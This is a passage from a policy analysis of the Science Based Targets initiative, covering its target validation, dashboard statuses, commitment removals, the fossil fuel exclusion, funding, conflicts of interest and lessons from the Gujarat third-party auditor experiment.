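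The reviewer therefore did not have to judge how ambitious a target was, because the SBTi had already done so when it wrote the options. The 50% cut works out at about 4.2% a year, the usual Version 1 rate. This makes sense for a validator with thousands of small applicants, since a full desk review of a bakery, for example, would cost far more than the climate benefit could justify. The SBTi later lowered the limit to 250 employees and then added tests of revenue and assets. Small companies now have their own checklist, and SBTi Services allows up to 60 business days for the review once it has the necessary information.

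The weakness of this route is that small companies need no near-term figure for scope 3. At Ellab (2023), a Danish company that published its validation report, scope 3 made up 93.88% of base-year emissions, and the report compares the company's scope 3 target with a 2°C pathway. A small company with the same profile could get a near-term target approved that quantified cuts to only the other 6%, and the dashboard would still list both as companies with targets.

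### What reviewers do not examine

Reviewers look for errors in a company's emissions data, but they don't measure anything or inspect its sites. Comparing the inventory with public reports can expose a missing factory, but not a faulty fuel meter whose readings the company used in every report. Cochrane calls validation a "limited-assurance decision process", which could mislead a reader who knows the term from auditing, because the assurance concerns whether the target meets the criteria. Under the SBTi's *Net Zero Standard Criteria V1.0*, SBTi Services can withdraw its approval if wrong data led it to approve a target that should have failed. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but SBTi Services can act only after somebody discovers the error.

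The company chooses the method, so reviewers have to accept a correctly calculated target even if another permitted method would have produced a much stricter one.

The largest gap in the review concerns how a company will reach its target. Under Version 2.0, reviewers will confirm that a company has a transition plan with the required parts, but they will not judge the plan's quality. A steelmaker could submit a complete plan that depended on cheap hydrogen arriving by 2030, and a reviewer who thought this unlikely would have no grounds to reject the submission. The new version does require approval of the target at the highest level of governance, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. That approval makes it harder for a board to disown the target later, but it gives little indication of whether the company can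 meet it.

The date of an approval matters as well. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, another law firm's guide, companies can submit under Version 1 until the end of January 2028, although Version 2.0 reviews should begin in February 2027. For about a year, two competitors could therefore win approval in the same week under different criteria. Approvals also last a long time, because companies only have to review their targets every five years. SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026) reports that just over 300 of the more than 11,600 companies with validated targets are due for review by the end of 2026.

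An outsider can therefore conclude from a pass that, by the company's own figures, its target met the SBTi's minimum on a certain date. This is still useful because it rules out targets that omit most of a large company's emissions or rely on offsets, which few customers could check for themselves.

### Pass or fail, or a grade

The SBTi already grades approved targets roughly, by classifying them according to the temperature goal they fit. This used to separate 1.5°C targets from weaker ones, but most new targets now have to meet 1.5°C, so nearly all of them get the same label. Shein and H&M both have it, although Hans and Mooldijk judge H&M's climate strategy to be much sounder.

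The best argument for pass/fail is that it is easy to use. A retailer that asks 500 suppliers for validated targets needs a yes or no from each and has no time to study their methods. A single pass mark also leaves less to argue about. If a validator awarded grades from A to D, it would have to defend every grade boundary as well as the pass mark, and any company just below a boundary would have a reason to dispute its result.

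Grades would also need a common scale, and the SBTi's methods don't provide one. There is no obvious way to rank a 42% cut in a company's total emissions against a promise that 70% of its suppliers will set targets. The wider choice of scope 3 targets in Version 2.0 will make such comparisons harder.

A poorly chosen scale could even reward the wrong thing. In comments on a draft of Version 2.0, NewClimate Institute's *Input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025) objects to most revenue-based measures because they depend on prices. Suppose a carmaker sells equal numbers of petrol and electric cars at €20,000 each, so electric cars bring in half its revenue. If it raises the electric price to €30,000 and still sells the same number of each, the electric share of revenue rises to 60%. A grade based on that share would improve while emissions stayed the same.

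A pass/fail mark gives companies no credit for exceeding the minimum. If the minimum is a 42% cut in emissions, a company that promises 60% gets the same approval as one that promises 42%, but takes on more cost and a greater risk of failure. The validator also has to choose between raising the minimum, which will make some companies leave, and lowering it, which makes approval mean less. With grades, it could keep the companies with weaker targets and still show which ones had promised more.

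But grading targets more finely might not have separated Shein from H&M. Hans and Mooldijk's criticism concerns the companies' climate strategies, and a company with a weak strategy can still set a strict target. To tell the two apart, reviewers would have to judge whether each company's plans were likely to work. That would require more expertise and discretion than checking a target against numbered criteria, and companies would have better grounds for disputing the results.

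An easier improvement would be to keep the pass mark and publish more of what the reviewers already know. The validation report is more detailed than the dashboard and gives results for each criterion, but SBTi Services sends it to the company, and outsiders can read it only if the company releases it, as Ellab did. SBTi Services could publish those results for every approved target, along with the method the company used and any exceptions it relied on, and leave out commercially sensitive figures. Buyers would still see whether a target had passed, and investors or researchers could rank companies on their own scales.

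## Handling missed deadlines, withdrawals and excluded industries

SBTi Services keeps its refusals private, but the SBTi publicly labels companies that promise a target and don't submit it in time. It is more lenient with companies whose approved targets go out of date, and it doesn't accept most fossil fuel companies.

### Statuses on the dashboard

A company that makes a commitment has 24 months to submit its target. Under the SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022), which applied from January 2023, a company that signed on 20 July 2021 had until 31 July 2023. If it submitted by then, its commitment stayed "active" while reviewers considered the target. Signing a second commitment letter didn't extend the deadline, and the SBTi gave no new extensions to individual companies. It could make exceptions for a whole industry, for example while developing a method the industry needed.

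The SBTi renamed the main statuses in September 2026, as Frerichs had announced in *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (2026).

| Event | Main status (earlier name) | Did the company have an approved target of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises to submit a target | Commitment to Set Targets (Committed) | No |
| SBTi Services approves the target | Validated Targets (Targets Set) | Yes |
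| The company misses the deadline, withdraws its promise or merges into another company | Commitment Removed (same name) | No |
| The company fails to make a required update to an approved target | The SBTi changes the target's status | Yes |

Near-term and net-zero targets have separate statuses, so a company can have a validated near-term target while its net-zero commitment is marked as removed.

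The loss of an approved target is harder to find on the dashboard than a broken promise to submit one. In July 2025 the SBTi (2025) announced more detailed labels for both commitments and targets, including "expired" and "withdrawn". *Forging the Next Chapter* (Smith, 2025) described a main category called "Previous Targets" for companies whose targets were no longer active. The version the SBTi adopted in August 2026 has only the three main categories in the table, so a lapsed target can appear only in the more detailed labels beneath them. On the dashboard that autumn, the detailed label for each of 2 Sisters Food Group's targets was "Other".

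Press reports often blur the difference between missing a deadline and withdrawing a commitment. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* named Microsoft and Unilever among the brands "retracting" their commitments in March 2024. Microsoft had missed a deadline for submitting a net-zero target, and its approved near-term target was still valid, but a reader could take "retracting" to mean that it had given up its goals or lost an approved target.

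### The March 2024 removals

Between June 2019 and October 2021, 1,045 companies joined Business Ambition for 1.5°C, a campaign to persuade companies to set stricter targets. Many of them promised a net-zero target, although the SBTi didn't publish its Net-Zero Standard until October 2021. The SBTi therefore started their 24-month period only when it began validating targets against that standard, which made the deadline 31 January 2024. A company that joined in June 2019 had more than four and a half years to meet it.

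SBTi analyzed 971 of these companies in its final report on the campaign, *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024). Of the 590 that had promised net-zero targets, 351 had set one or were waiting for a decision. On 7 March 2024, SBTi marked the other 239 as "commitment removed", including Microsoft, Walmart, Unilever and Procter & Gamble.

The SBTi reported that 84% of the 971 companies had set a target or were in validation, and that 29% had lost a commitment. At least 131 companies were in both groups. A company that had set its near-term target but not its net-zero target counted as a success in the first figure and a failure in the second. According to SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024), 60% of the 239 had near-term targets.

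News reports mostly blamed scope 3. Bloomberg (2024) called it the biggest barrier companies had identified, and 54% of respondents to an SBTi survey selected it. But 84% of respondents already had some kind of target, so the survey mostly reflects the views of companies that had not failed altogether. The SBTi also asked companies that had missed the deadline for their reasons, and 62 replied. *1.5°C Targets*, by the sustainable business consultancy BSR, lists the three most common reasons as the late publication of the net-zero rules, doubts about whether the targets were feasible, and scope 3.

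Other explanations were more mundane. Some companies had lost track of their commitments when staff left. At least one updated its near-term target without realizing that its net-zero commitment was about to expire. Airlines complained that they had no guidance for their industry, and other companies objected that the SBTi had changed its requirements during the campaign.

The largest companies said their plans hadn't changed. Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* says the removal "in no way impacts" the company's pursuit of its goals, which include becoming carbon negative by 2030. *Microsoft, P&G, Unilever and Walmart among 239 companies to miss net-zero deadline* (2024), from the sustainable business news site Trellis, reports the other replies. Walmart said it was still analyzing its scope 3 emissions. Procter & Gamble pointed to its validated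 near-term targets. Unilever blamed a difference between the SBTi's definition of net zero and that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

By 2025, only 17 of the 239 companies had returned with a validated net-zero target, including Gap, S&P Global and British American Tobacco, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*. Fourteen of the 239, including Unilever and Johnson & Johnson, had near-term targets validated after the removals. The SBTi doesn't disclose pending reviews, so some of the remaining companies may have been waiting for a decision on a net-zero target. Of the 62 companies that explained their lapse in 2024, 92% had said they still intended to submit targets. Trellis asked ten of the companies without validated net-zero targets about their plans, and seven didn't reply. A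 few had turned to other climate standards.

### Removal as a sanction

BSR argues that removing expired commitments is crucial for holding companies accountable. On this reading, the March 2024 removals were a success for the SBTi because they showed that it enforced its deadline. The list of removals included Microsoft and Walmart, which a validator trying to please its most prominent participants would probably have left off.

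The SBTi used to be less strict. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) compares three versions of its policy. Under the 2018 version, the SBTi could waive the deadline for a company that showed "good faith". In 2020 it offered 12-month extensions to most existing participants. Companies that still failed to submit disappeared from the dashboard, and the SBTi's downloadable data contained no record of their promises. Kaspereit had to recover the missing names from old copies of the dashboard in the Internet Archive. He estimates that a researcher using only the current data could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years.

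The 2022 policy replaced this with what Kaspereit calls "name-and-shame", but companies that withdrew between its publication in November 2022 and 31 January 2023 avoided the label. The SBTi left these companies out of its analysis of the campaign, so its 29% figure understates the share of companies that broke their promises.

It is less clear that the threat of removal made companies act. The SBTi thinks the deadline may have motivated the 9% of submissions that arrived in the final three months. But if companies had submitted at a steady rate, any three months would have brought in 12.5% of submissions over a two-year period, or about 5% over the whole period since June 2019. The 9% falls between these figures, so it doesn't establish a rush. The SBTi had also been sending companies frequent reminders, which could explain any increase.

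The removals don't seem to have deterred other companies from submitting targets. The SBTi told Trellis that net-zero submissions more than doubled in 2024 and grew by nearly 30% in the first part of 2025. However, the label had few consequences for the companies on the list. They kept any near-term targets they had and could clear the label at any time by getting the missing target approved. They could not make the same commitment again, but they didn't need one to submit a target.

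The label also applied only to companies that had made a commitment. Intel told Trellis that it had declined to take part because the SBTi's standards gave no credit for its past reductions or for emissions avoided through artificial intelligence. Intel therefore had no commitment for the SBTi to remove, and did not receive the label. A cautious company could reasonably conclude that it was safer to say nothing until its target was ready.

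Version 2.0 partly accommodates that caution. According to ESG Dive (2026), companies will need internal approval to pursue science-based targets but won't have to make a public declaration. The SBTi said it wanted to reduce the reputational and legal risks of promising net zero before a company has targets and plans to support it. The dashboard still has a status for companies that choose to commit publicly, but if fewer do, the public will learn less about companies that try to set a target and give up.

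Removal worked better as a correction to the public record than as a punishment. One company had complained to the SBTi that too many of its peers were talking about science-based targets that had never been validated. After March 2024, customers could check such claims, which is a benefit even if few of the 239 companies changed their plans.

A label can also be unfair to a company that has done most of what it promised. Kaspereit describes a company that submits its target on time, has it refused and is still revising it when the 24 months end. The policy's wording suggests that the SBTi could mark the company's commitment as removed. Kaspereit thinks such a company might sue for damage to its reputation, though he hasn't examined the legal question in depth.

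The label gives little information about a company's reasons, as Amazon's case shows. The SBTi removed Amazon's commitment in the summer of 2023. Bloomberg attributes this to a disagreement over methodology, and Amazon had already co-founded a rival pledge with looser rules on offsets. Under its 2022 policy, the SBTi sorted removals into expired commitments, withdrawn commitments and changes such as mergers. A company that let its commitment expire because it rejected the method would therefore look the same as one that let it expire because its sustainability manager had left. Investors would probably want to know the reason, because a company that rejects the method is unlikely to submit a target later.

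### The five-year review

Approved targets can also go out of date. Since 2019 the SBTi has required companies to review them at least every five years against its current criteria. The SBTi said in 2025 that this is "not a review of progress made", so a company that had cut no emissions could pass if its target still met the criteria. Even a company well ahead of schedule might have to replace an old target based on 2°C.

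The SBTi published a detailed timetable in July 2025 and loosened it a year later. For a company whose targets appeared on the dashboard in March 2021, the review began at the end of March 2026. Under the original timetable, the company had to send SBTi Services the results by the end of September 2026 and submit any new targets by the end of March 2027.

Under the revised timetable in SBTi's *What companies need to know about updates to the Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026), the March deadline stays, but the September one is optional for companies that already know they must update their targets. A company has to send in the form only if it wants more time, seeks a waiver, or doubts that it needs new targets. The status of a company that knows it must update can't change before March 2027, so for a full year after the review begins, the public can't tell from the dashboard whether it is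 working on new targets or ignoring the requirement.

In her updated post, Smith explains that a company waiting for a new SBTi standard can ask for up to 18 more months. If the company in the example were waiting for a standard for its industry, its deadline could move to the end of September 2028, when its approved targets would be seven and a half years old.

A less conspicuous change to the five-year review rule may matter more. Originally, a company had to update all its scope 1, 2 and 3 targets to restart the five-year period. Now the period starts from the most recent publication of "one or more targets". Under that wording, a company could update only its scope 1 target in the fourth year and put off reviewing an old scope 3 target until the ninth.

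The SBTi has a good reason for some of this flexibility. Version 2.0 will open for submissions in February 2027, and it would be wasteful to make a company prepare new targets under Version 1 and then start again. The SBTi grants extensions only to companies that can show they are ready to move to the new standard. But it considers these requests case by case, and it had stopped doing that for commitments because it allowed so many delays. The SBTi also has an interest in being lenient, since every lapsed target could reduce the number of validated companies it reports.

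The transition can also leave a company with conflicting instructions. *Continuing Use of Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1* (SBTi, 2026) advises companies with targets for 2030 or later to keep them and set new ones from 2028. Yet if the company in the example had a 2030 target that no longer met the criteria, the review would require a new one by March 2027. The SBTi has promised a renewal policy for the last quarter of 2026, which ESG Dive expects to bring parts of Version 2.0 into the guidance for companies with existing targets. That policy will need to specify which instruction such a company should follow.

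### The fossil fuel exclusion

Fossil fuel companies mostly don't face these deadlines, because the SBTi stopped accepting commitments and targets from them in March 2022. The policy, set out in SBTi's *Oil and Gas*, bars any company directly involved in finding, extracting or producing oil, gas or coal, whatever share of its revenue this provides. It also bars most companies whose main business is refining or selling these fuels, or serving the companies that produce them.

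There are four exceptions:

- companies that earn less than 50% of their revenue from selling, transmitting or distributing fossil fuels, or less than 50% from supplying equipment or services to fossil fuel companies;
- companies that earn less than 5% of their revenue from commercial extraction, such as a coal mine;
- electric utilities that mine coal for their own power stations;
- subsidiaries of fossil fuel companies, if they are not fossil fuel companies themselves.

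A supermarket chain that gets 30% of its revenue from petrol stations can therefore join, but a fuel retailer that gets 60% from them cannot. The 5% exception is hard to reconcile with the rule that any involvement in extraction disqualifies a company. It also favors large, diversified companies. A conglomerate with €50 billion in revenue could earn nearly €2.5 billion from coal mines and remain eligible, while a company whose only business is one small mine would be ineligible.

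Under the SBTi's rule on subsidiaries, an oil company can't create a subsidiary just to get a target approved for a convenient part of its emissions. The SBTi also adds a footnote to the target of any subsidiary whose parent is ineligible.

When the policy took effect, the SBTi removed 16 companies from the dashboard, including the oilfield service companies Halliburton and Schlumberger. These companies had not necessarily missed a deadline. Fossil fuel companies that already had approved targets could keep them for five years from the date of approval.

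The SBTi meant the exclusion to last until it had a standard for oil and gas. It had begun work on one in 2019 with a group that included Shell, bp, Eni and Total, and published a draft in 2020. It paused the project in 2021 because opinions on the draft differed widely and the general Net-Zero Standard took priority. Work resumed in 2022, and in 2024 the SBTi convened a new advisory group of experts from companies, universities and campaign organizations.

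Shell, Norway's Aker BP and Canada's Enbridge left that group from late 2024. According to Reuters' *Global oil and gas emissions standard put on pause after Shell, others*, which cites the Financial Times, the draft would have required companies to stop opening new fields when they submitted their climate plans, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. *Energy Firms Retreat From Global Net Zero Standard Setter* (White, 2025) reports that Shell said the draft didn't reflect the industry's view "in any substantive way", and that Aker BP said it had little ability to influence the outcome. These complaints are some evidence that the SBTi was resisting pressure from the companies it would have to judge.

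In April 2025 the SBTi paused the project. It denied that the departures had caused this and told Reuters that the "sole reason" was the large amount of work remaining. Its own account of the decision gives broader reasons, including "technical viability and market readiness". The loss of major producers presumably made the standard less ready for the market, so the departures may have contributed indirectly. But the SBTi was also rewriting its main standard at the time, and the public evidence is not enough to separate the two explanations. In February 2026 it published research on possible pathways for the industry, without turning them into criteria. It plans to define the project's scope again from 2027, eight years after the work began.

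### Excluding dangerous applicants or approving them under weak rules

If the SBTi had dropped the ban on new fields, Shell might have stayed. But approval is pass/fail, so an oil company that was expanding production could have held the same approval as a wind turbine manufacturer. Customers would have had less reason to trust either company's target, and the oil company would have gained the most from the confusion.

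Excluding oil companies also has a drawback, because the SBTi doesn't examine their targets and they go on making their own claims. Shell told Reuters that it had set its targets using 1.5°C scenarios, which it believes shows they align with the Paris Agreement. A validator that accepted oil companies under weak rules could at least make them publish comparable figures, and then tighten the rules over time.

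This plan would work only if the companies stayed when the rules became stricter. Shell, Aker BP and Enbridge left because of draft rules that did not yet apply to them. Companies that had already been approved might be more reluctant to leave because they would lose that approval, but they would also have more influence over the validator because their departure would embarrass it.

The SBTi can tolerate the exclusion partly because it can still affect fossil fuels indirectly. When a carmaker or an airline meets its target, it should reduce demand for oil. The SBTi's standard for financial institutions also sets 2030 as the deadline for them to stop financing companies engaged in new oil and gas production. A validator of AI safety thresholds would have less indirect influence. If it excluded the developers of the most dangerous models, it would judge only the thresholds that mattered least,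 and customer pressure would have little effect on a model that its developer used only internally.

A better course would be to publish strict criteria, let any company apply and reject those that fail. The abandoned draft came close to this. Perhaps no large oil producer would have applied, but investors could have compared Shell's targets with a published minimum instead of relying on Shell's own judgment. But the validator has to pay for years of work on a standard that may attract few applicants.

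## Paying for the validator and protecting its independence

The SBTi earns nothing from a standard until companies submit targets under it, and it worked on its oil and gas draft for years without reaching that point. It pays for such work with foundation grants and the fees companies pay for validation. Either way, it depends on funders who may care what the criteria require.

### What companies pay

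SBTi Services charges by company size and type of target. *SBTi explained* (Froment, 2026), a guide from the carbon accounting company Normative, lists prices from September 2025.

| Service | Small company | Revenue below €1 billion | Revenue of €1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term target | £1,000 | £8,462 | £10,962 |
| Net-zero target | £1,000 | £8,462 | £10,962 |
| Both together | £1,980 | £12,885 | £16,731 |
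| Update of existing targets | No separate price | £4,231 | £5,385 |
| Extra target for land use or buildings | No separate price | £6,538 | £8,654 |

A company with €1 billion in revenue pays about 0.002% of that revenue to have both targets reviewed. A small company with £2 million in revenue pays about 0.1%, although its review takes much less work. When the SBTi raised the small-company fee from $1,000 to $1,250, it offered waivers to developing-country firms with revenue below $10 million.

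The fee covers one submission, and Froment warns that a company pays again if it has to resubmit. SBTi Services therefore loses no money when it refuses a target, unless the company gives up. It also depends little on any one company, since the £16,731 package (about $22,000) is 0.3% of what it earned in its first six months of trading. A validator with only a handful of AI developers as clients would not have this protection.

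The financial pressure comes from companies as a group. If the SBTi tightened its scope 3 rules and 200 companies with revenue below €1 billion decided not to seek either target, SBTi Services would lose £12,885 in fees from each, or about £2.6 million in total.

### What the accounts show

SBTi's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) reports group income of $28.5 million, excluding a little bank interest, from the charity's founding in June 2023 to December 2024. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Financial history SCIENCE BASED TARGETS INITIATIVE*, showed no later accounts in May 2026.

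| Source | Amount | Share of income | Share without the CDP payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fees | $7.0 million | 24.6% | 38% |
| One-off payment from CDP | $10.3 million | 36% | – |
| Other core grants | $10.5 million | 37% | 57% |
| Grants for particular projects | $0.8 million | 2.6% | 4% |

CDP made the one-off payment when the SBTi separated from its founding partners. The IKEA Foundation is the only other core funder the SBTi lists for the period, so it presumably gave the remaining $10.5 million in core grants.

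SBTi's *How we are funded* gives the same 24.6% share for fees but describes the period as the "12 months" to December 2024. The accounts cover 18 months, and SBTi Services traded only in the last six. A full year of fees at the same rate would have come to about $14 million, more than all the grants in the accounts apart from the CDP payment. The SBTi therefore probably depends more on fees, and less on grants, than its funding page suggests.

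### The Bezos Earth Fund and other donors

The Bezos Earth Fund, a $10 billion climate and nature fund created by Amazon's founder, awarded the SBTi $18 million in 2021. According to *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group*, e-mc2.gr's repost of a Guardian report, the Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation were the SBTi's two core funders and together supplied 61% of its funding.

The Earth Fund's support has ended, and the SBTi now lists it as a past funder. Reports differ on the reason. Energy Connects' *Bezos Earth Fund Cuts Ties With Climate Standards Group, FT Says* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the fund stopped after SBTi staff complained about its influence. It adds that some people saw the decision as a response to President Trump's policies. ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative* instead reports that the fund had agreed to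 three years of support and made its last payment in November 2023, and that the SBTi did not seek more.

The Trump explanation is unlikely, at least for the money already promised, because the last payment came more than a year before he returned to office. Either side could still have let the arrangement lapse because of the staff complaints. Donor influence was a sensitive subject after the April 2024 dispute over letting companies use environmental attribute certificates for scope 3 emissions.

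There is some evidence that the money did not buy lenient treatment. The SBTi removed Amazon's commitment in the summer of 2023, before the Earth Fund's last payment, and Amazon had once been a core funder. But this only shows that the SBTi applied an existing deadline. A donor that wanted to influence the SBTi would gain more by shaping the criteria, which outsiders would find harder to detect.

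With the Earth Fund gone, the SBTi relies heavily on one foundation. To replace $10.5 million, SBTi Services would need about 600 more companies to buy the £12,885 package. A foundation has less reason than an applicant to want weak criteria, because it has no target to get approved. But it may have strong views about which climate solutions the criteria should favor.

Companies have also paid directly for work on standards. The SBTi's past project funders include the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the cement maker Lafarge Holcim and the food company Danone. A steelmaker that helps pay for steel criteria has an interest in what they require. The SBTi's March 2025 list has three funders, all philanthropic, which removes this conflict for now.

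### The charity and its subsidiary

The main structural safeguard is the division between the charity and SBTi Services. Within the charity, a Technical Council of outside experts approves the criteria and the trustees adopt them. SBTi Services has its own board of directors, and SBTi's *Validation services* describes it as a "distinct legal entity" that operates independently from the standard setter.

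This arrangement removes some conflicts of interest. A reviewer who wants to help a particular company cannot change the criteria to suit it, and the staff who write the criteria do not decide on individual submissions. Outsiders can also see from the separate accounts what the validation business earns and spends.

The charity still owns all of SBTi Services after the split and is entitled to its profits, which the subsidiary hands over as a tax-free donation under the UK's Gift Aid rules. In its first six months, SBTi Services earned $7.0 million and spent $2.6 million, leaving a profit of $4.4 million that it still held at the end of 2024.

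The SBTi says the fees are meant to recover the cost of running and improving the validation service, but the income was 2.7 times the subsidiary's recorded costs. The true margin may be lower, since the charity may have paid some shared costs and SBTi Services needed money for new software. Even so, $4.4 million is a large sum for the charity, equal to 43% of what the group spent on its charitable activities in the whole period.

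ImpactAlpha's *Science Based Targets Initiative meets realpolitik on the path to Net Zero* identifies the underlying conflict of the SBTi setting the standards and also earning money from assessing companies against them. Suppose the charity's staff are choosing between a strict scope 3 rule and a looser one, and they know that the looser rule will attract more submissions and that the profit will help pay for their department. This could lead them to choose the looser rule, even if they write it openly and the reviewers at SBTi Services apply it honestly.

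The SBTi lists this dependence on Gift Aid from SBTi Services among its main risks. It also lists "challenges in maintaining market presence", and one remedy it proposes is a task force to resolve problems that make its standards difficult for companies to adopt. A third risk it lists is losing credibility by departing from scientific evidence. The trustees therefore recognize the pressure to maintain market presence and the pressure to follow the science, but they have to balance the two while the first brings in money.

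This doesn't prove that money has shaped the criteria, since an environmental charity with no fee income would also want more companies to take part. The SBTi has turned away oil companies that could have paid. It held $14 million in free reserves at the end of 2024, more than the group had spent in the whole period, so it could survive a sharp fall in applications for some time without loosening its rules.

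A stronger safeguard would be to set fees at cost, or to reserve the profit for independent checks on the reviewers' decisions. The charity would then need more donor money to write its criteria, which would make it more dependent on the IKEA Foundation. Long grants from several foundations would reduce both problems, and the SBTi's accounts include a plan to diversify its funding.

### Conflict-of-interest rules and ISEAL

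The SBTi also has rules for individuals. Its *Conflict of interest statement*, updated in April 2026, covers actual, potential and perceived conflicts. A perceived conflict exists if an unbiased observer could reasonably think someone's outside interests might affect their decisions. Staff, trustees and council members declare their interests every year, and a coordinator at each level of the organization handles any conflict, for example by keeping the person out of a decision. In severe cases, the SBTi can remove someone who failed to disclose a conflict.

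These rules work best for personal conflicts of interest. If a reviewer's sister runs an applicant's sustainability department, for example, a colleague can take over the review. Reassigning the review doesn't remove the conflict created by the organization's own need for fees, because every colleague has the same employer. The SBTi and SBTi Services also don't have fully separate staff, since a German subsidiary of the charity employs people who work for each of them.

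The SBTi's December 2023 statement listed as a conflict of interest any paid advice that an employee or representative gave a company on its target. The April 2026 update removed this example. The current statement also omits the earlier requirement that staff declare any connection with a company in the previous five years, although it is a summary and the internal policies may be stricter. Trellis' *6 things to know about SBTi's new strategic plan* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on the missing clause and describes the clause as a ban on advising companies, but it classed paid advice as a conflict that the SBTi would have to resolve.

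The SBTi says it manages conflicts of interest under the code of good practice of ISEAL, a membership organization for sustainability standards. Holder reports in *SBTi joins ISEAL in latest bid to strengthen governance and transparency* that ISEAL has admitted the SBTi as a "community member". This status gives outsiders less assurance than the separate one for members that have passed an independent evaluation against ISEAL's code. Academics have also scrutinized the SBTi, for example in *Governing climate credibility* (2026), the Oxford Smith School's review of governance at five standard setters.

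### Selling readiness assessments

In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the SBTi (2026) describes its new role as a "transformation partner" that helps companies meet their targets as well as set them. The plan includes private benchmarks that let companies compare their progress with their competitors'. Trellis points out that this could lead the SBTi into consulting. David Kennedy, the SBTi's chief executive, told the Journal that the new conflict statement was unrelated to the strategy and that the SBTi would work with groups of companies, not individual ones.

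On 14 July 2026, SBTi Services began selling assessments to individual companies. According to its *Readiness Assessment Service*, it charges corporates $4,200 and small or medium-sized companies $500, with discounts for the first 50 buyers. Only companies with validated targets can buy an assessment. Within about four weeks, a corporate gets a one-hour call with an analyst from the validation team, a draft report, a second call to discuss the draft and a final report.

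The analyst works out whether the company is in Category A or B under Version 2.0 and gives it a timetable. For each existing target, the analyst reports whether it already meets the new criteria, needs adjusting or needs replacing, and what the options are. The report also lists weaknesses in the company's emissions data and assurance.

There are practical reasons to offer the service. Version 2.0 changed the categories, target types and deadlines at once, and a company that misreads them could waste months on a submission that fails. Reviewers already explain why they refuse a target, so telling the company about the same problem earlier saves both sides work. The SBTi (2026) also hopes the reports will give companies more time to persuade executives and investors. The $4,200 fee is small compared with a corporate applicant's other costs, since Froment writes that most applicants already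 pay for outside help.

The first objection to this service is that the validation team has to judge its own colleagues' work. Suppose an analyst tells a manufacturer that its scope 1 target satisfies Version 2.0. The manufacturer submits the target a year later, and the lead reviewer thinks the analyst was wrong. The reviewer may still refuse the target, but this is harder because it means contradicting a report that SBTi Services sold and the manufacturer relied on. The service description doesn't bar the analyst from reviewing the same company's targets later.

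SBTi Services answers that the assessment is non-binding, doesn't count as advice and doesn't influence validation, which is a separate process. These terms protect it if a customer sues after a refusal, but they don't make the reviewer's decision any easier. The SBTi also promotes the service as a way to improve submissions, and if it does, some validation results will change. By saying that the assessment doesn't influence validation, the SBTi presumably means that buyers will get no favors, which outsiders currently can't check.

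The service also gives the group a reason to keep its rules complicated. If a tenth of the 4,299 corporates that had validated targets at the end of 2025 bought an assessment at full price, SBTi Services would earn about $1.8 million from companies that were unsure what the new standard required. Consultants could sell the same help without judging the result afterwards.

On balance, the service is defensible only if it is separated more firmly from target review. SBTi Services could staff it with analysts who never review targets and ask reviewers to decide without seeing the assessment. A free public tool could place companies in Category A or B, the simplest part of the service, because the category depends mostly on a few published figures.

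SBTi Services is also considering a subscription model, according to Trellis. Subscriptions would give it steadier income but could weaken its independence, because a company that disliked a decision could stop paying the next year. Under the current model, SBTi Services has already been paid when it refuses a target.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects an outside judge comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

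The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers picked 233 factories at random for the new arrangement and left the others under the old one. They changed several things together:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure the researchers called back-checks;
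- in the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had invented or adjusted the figures to let their clients pass.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully when the factory didn't pay them, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

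The factories under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollutants. The average cut was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report to the regulator. Because the researchers changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, the experiment can't show how much each change would achieve alone.

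### Applying the remedies to climate targets

The SBTi already uses part of the Gujarat arrangement when it reviews targets, but much less of it for the audits of emissions data that Version 2.0 requires.

| Remedy in Gujarat | The SBTi's target reviews | Audits of base-year data under Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assign the auditor at random | SBTi Services assigns the reviewers | The company hires its own auditor |
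| Auditors receive a flat fee from a central pool | The company pays SBTi Services a published fee | The company agrees a fee with its auditor and pays it |
| Independent engineers repeat a sample of readings | SBTi Services can audit approved targets at random, but doesn't publish the results | The SBTi doesn't verify the data independently |
| Accurate auditors earn more | None published | None published |

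The emissions audits look most like the old system in Gujarat, because a company can choose its auditor and replace one that asks too many questions. Professional rules and legal liability may restrain a large accounting firm more than they restrained Gujarat's auditors. The SBTi could test whether they do by paying a second auditor to recheck a random sample of inventories.

A company can't choose its reviewer at SBTi Services, which is a strength of having one validator. The SBTi could lose this strength because Version 2.0 allows for other validation bodies that the SBTi recognizes. If companies could choose among several bodies, each body would have a reason to be the most lenient. Randomly assigning companies to validators would prevent this while still allowing more than one validator.

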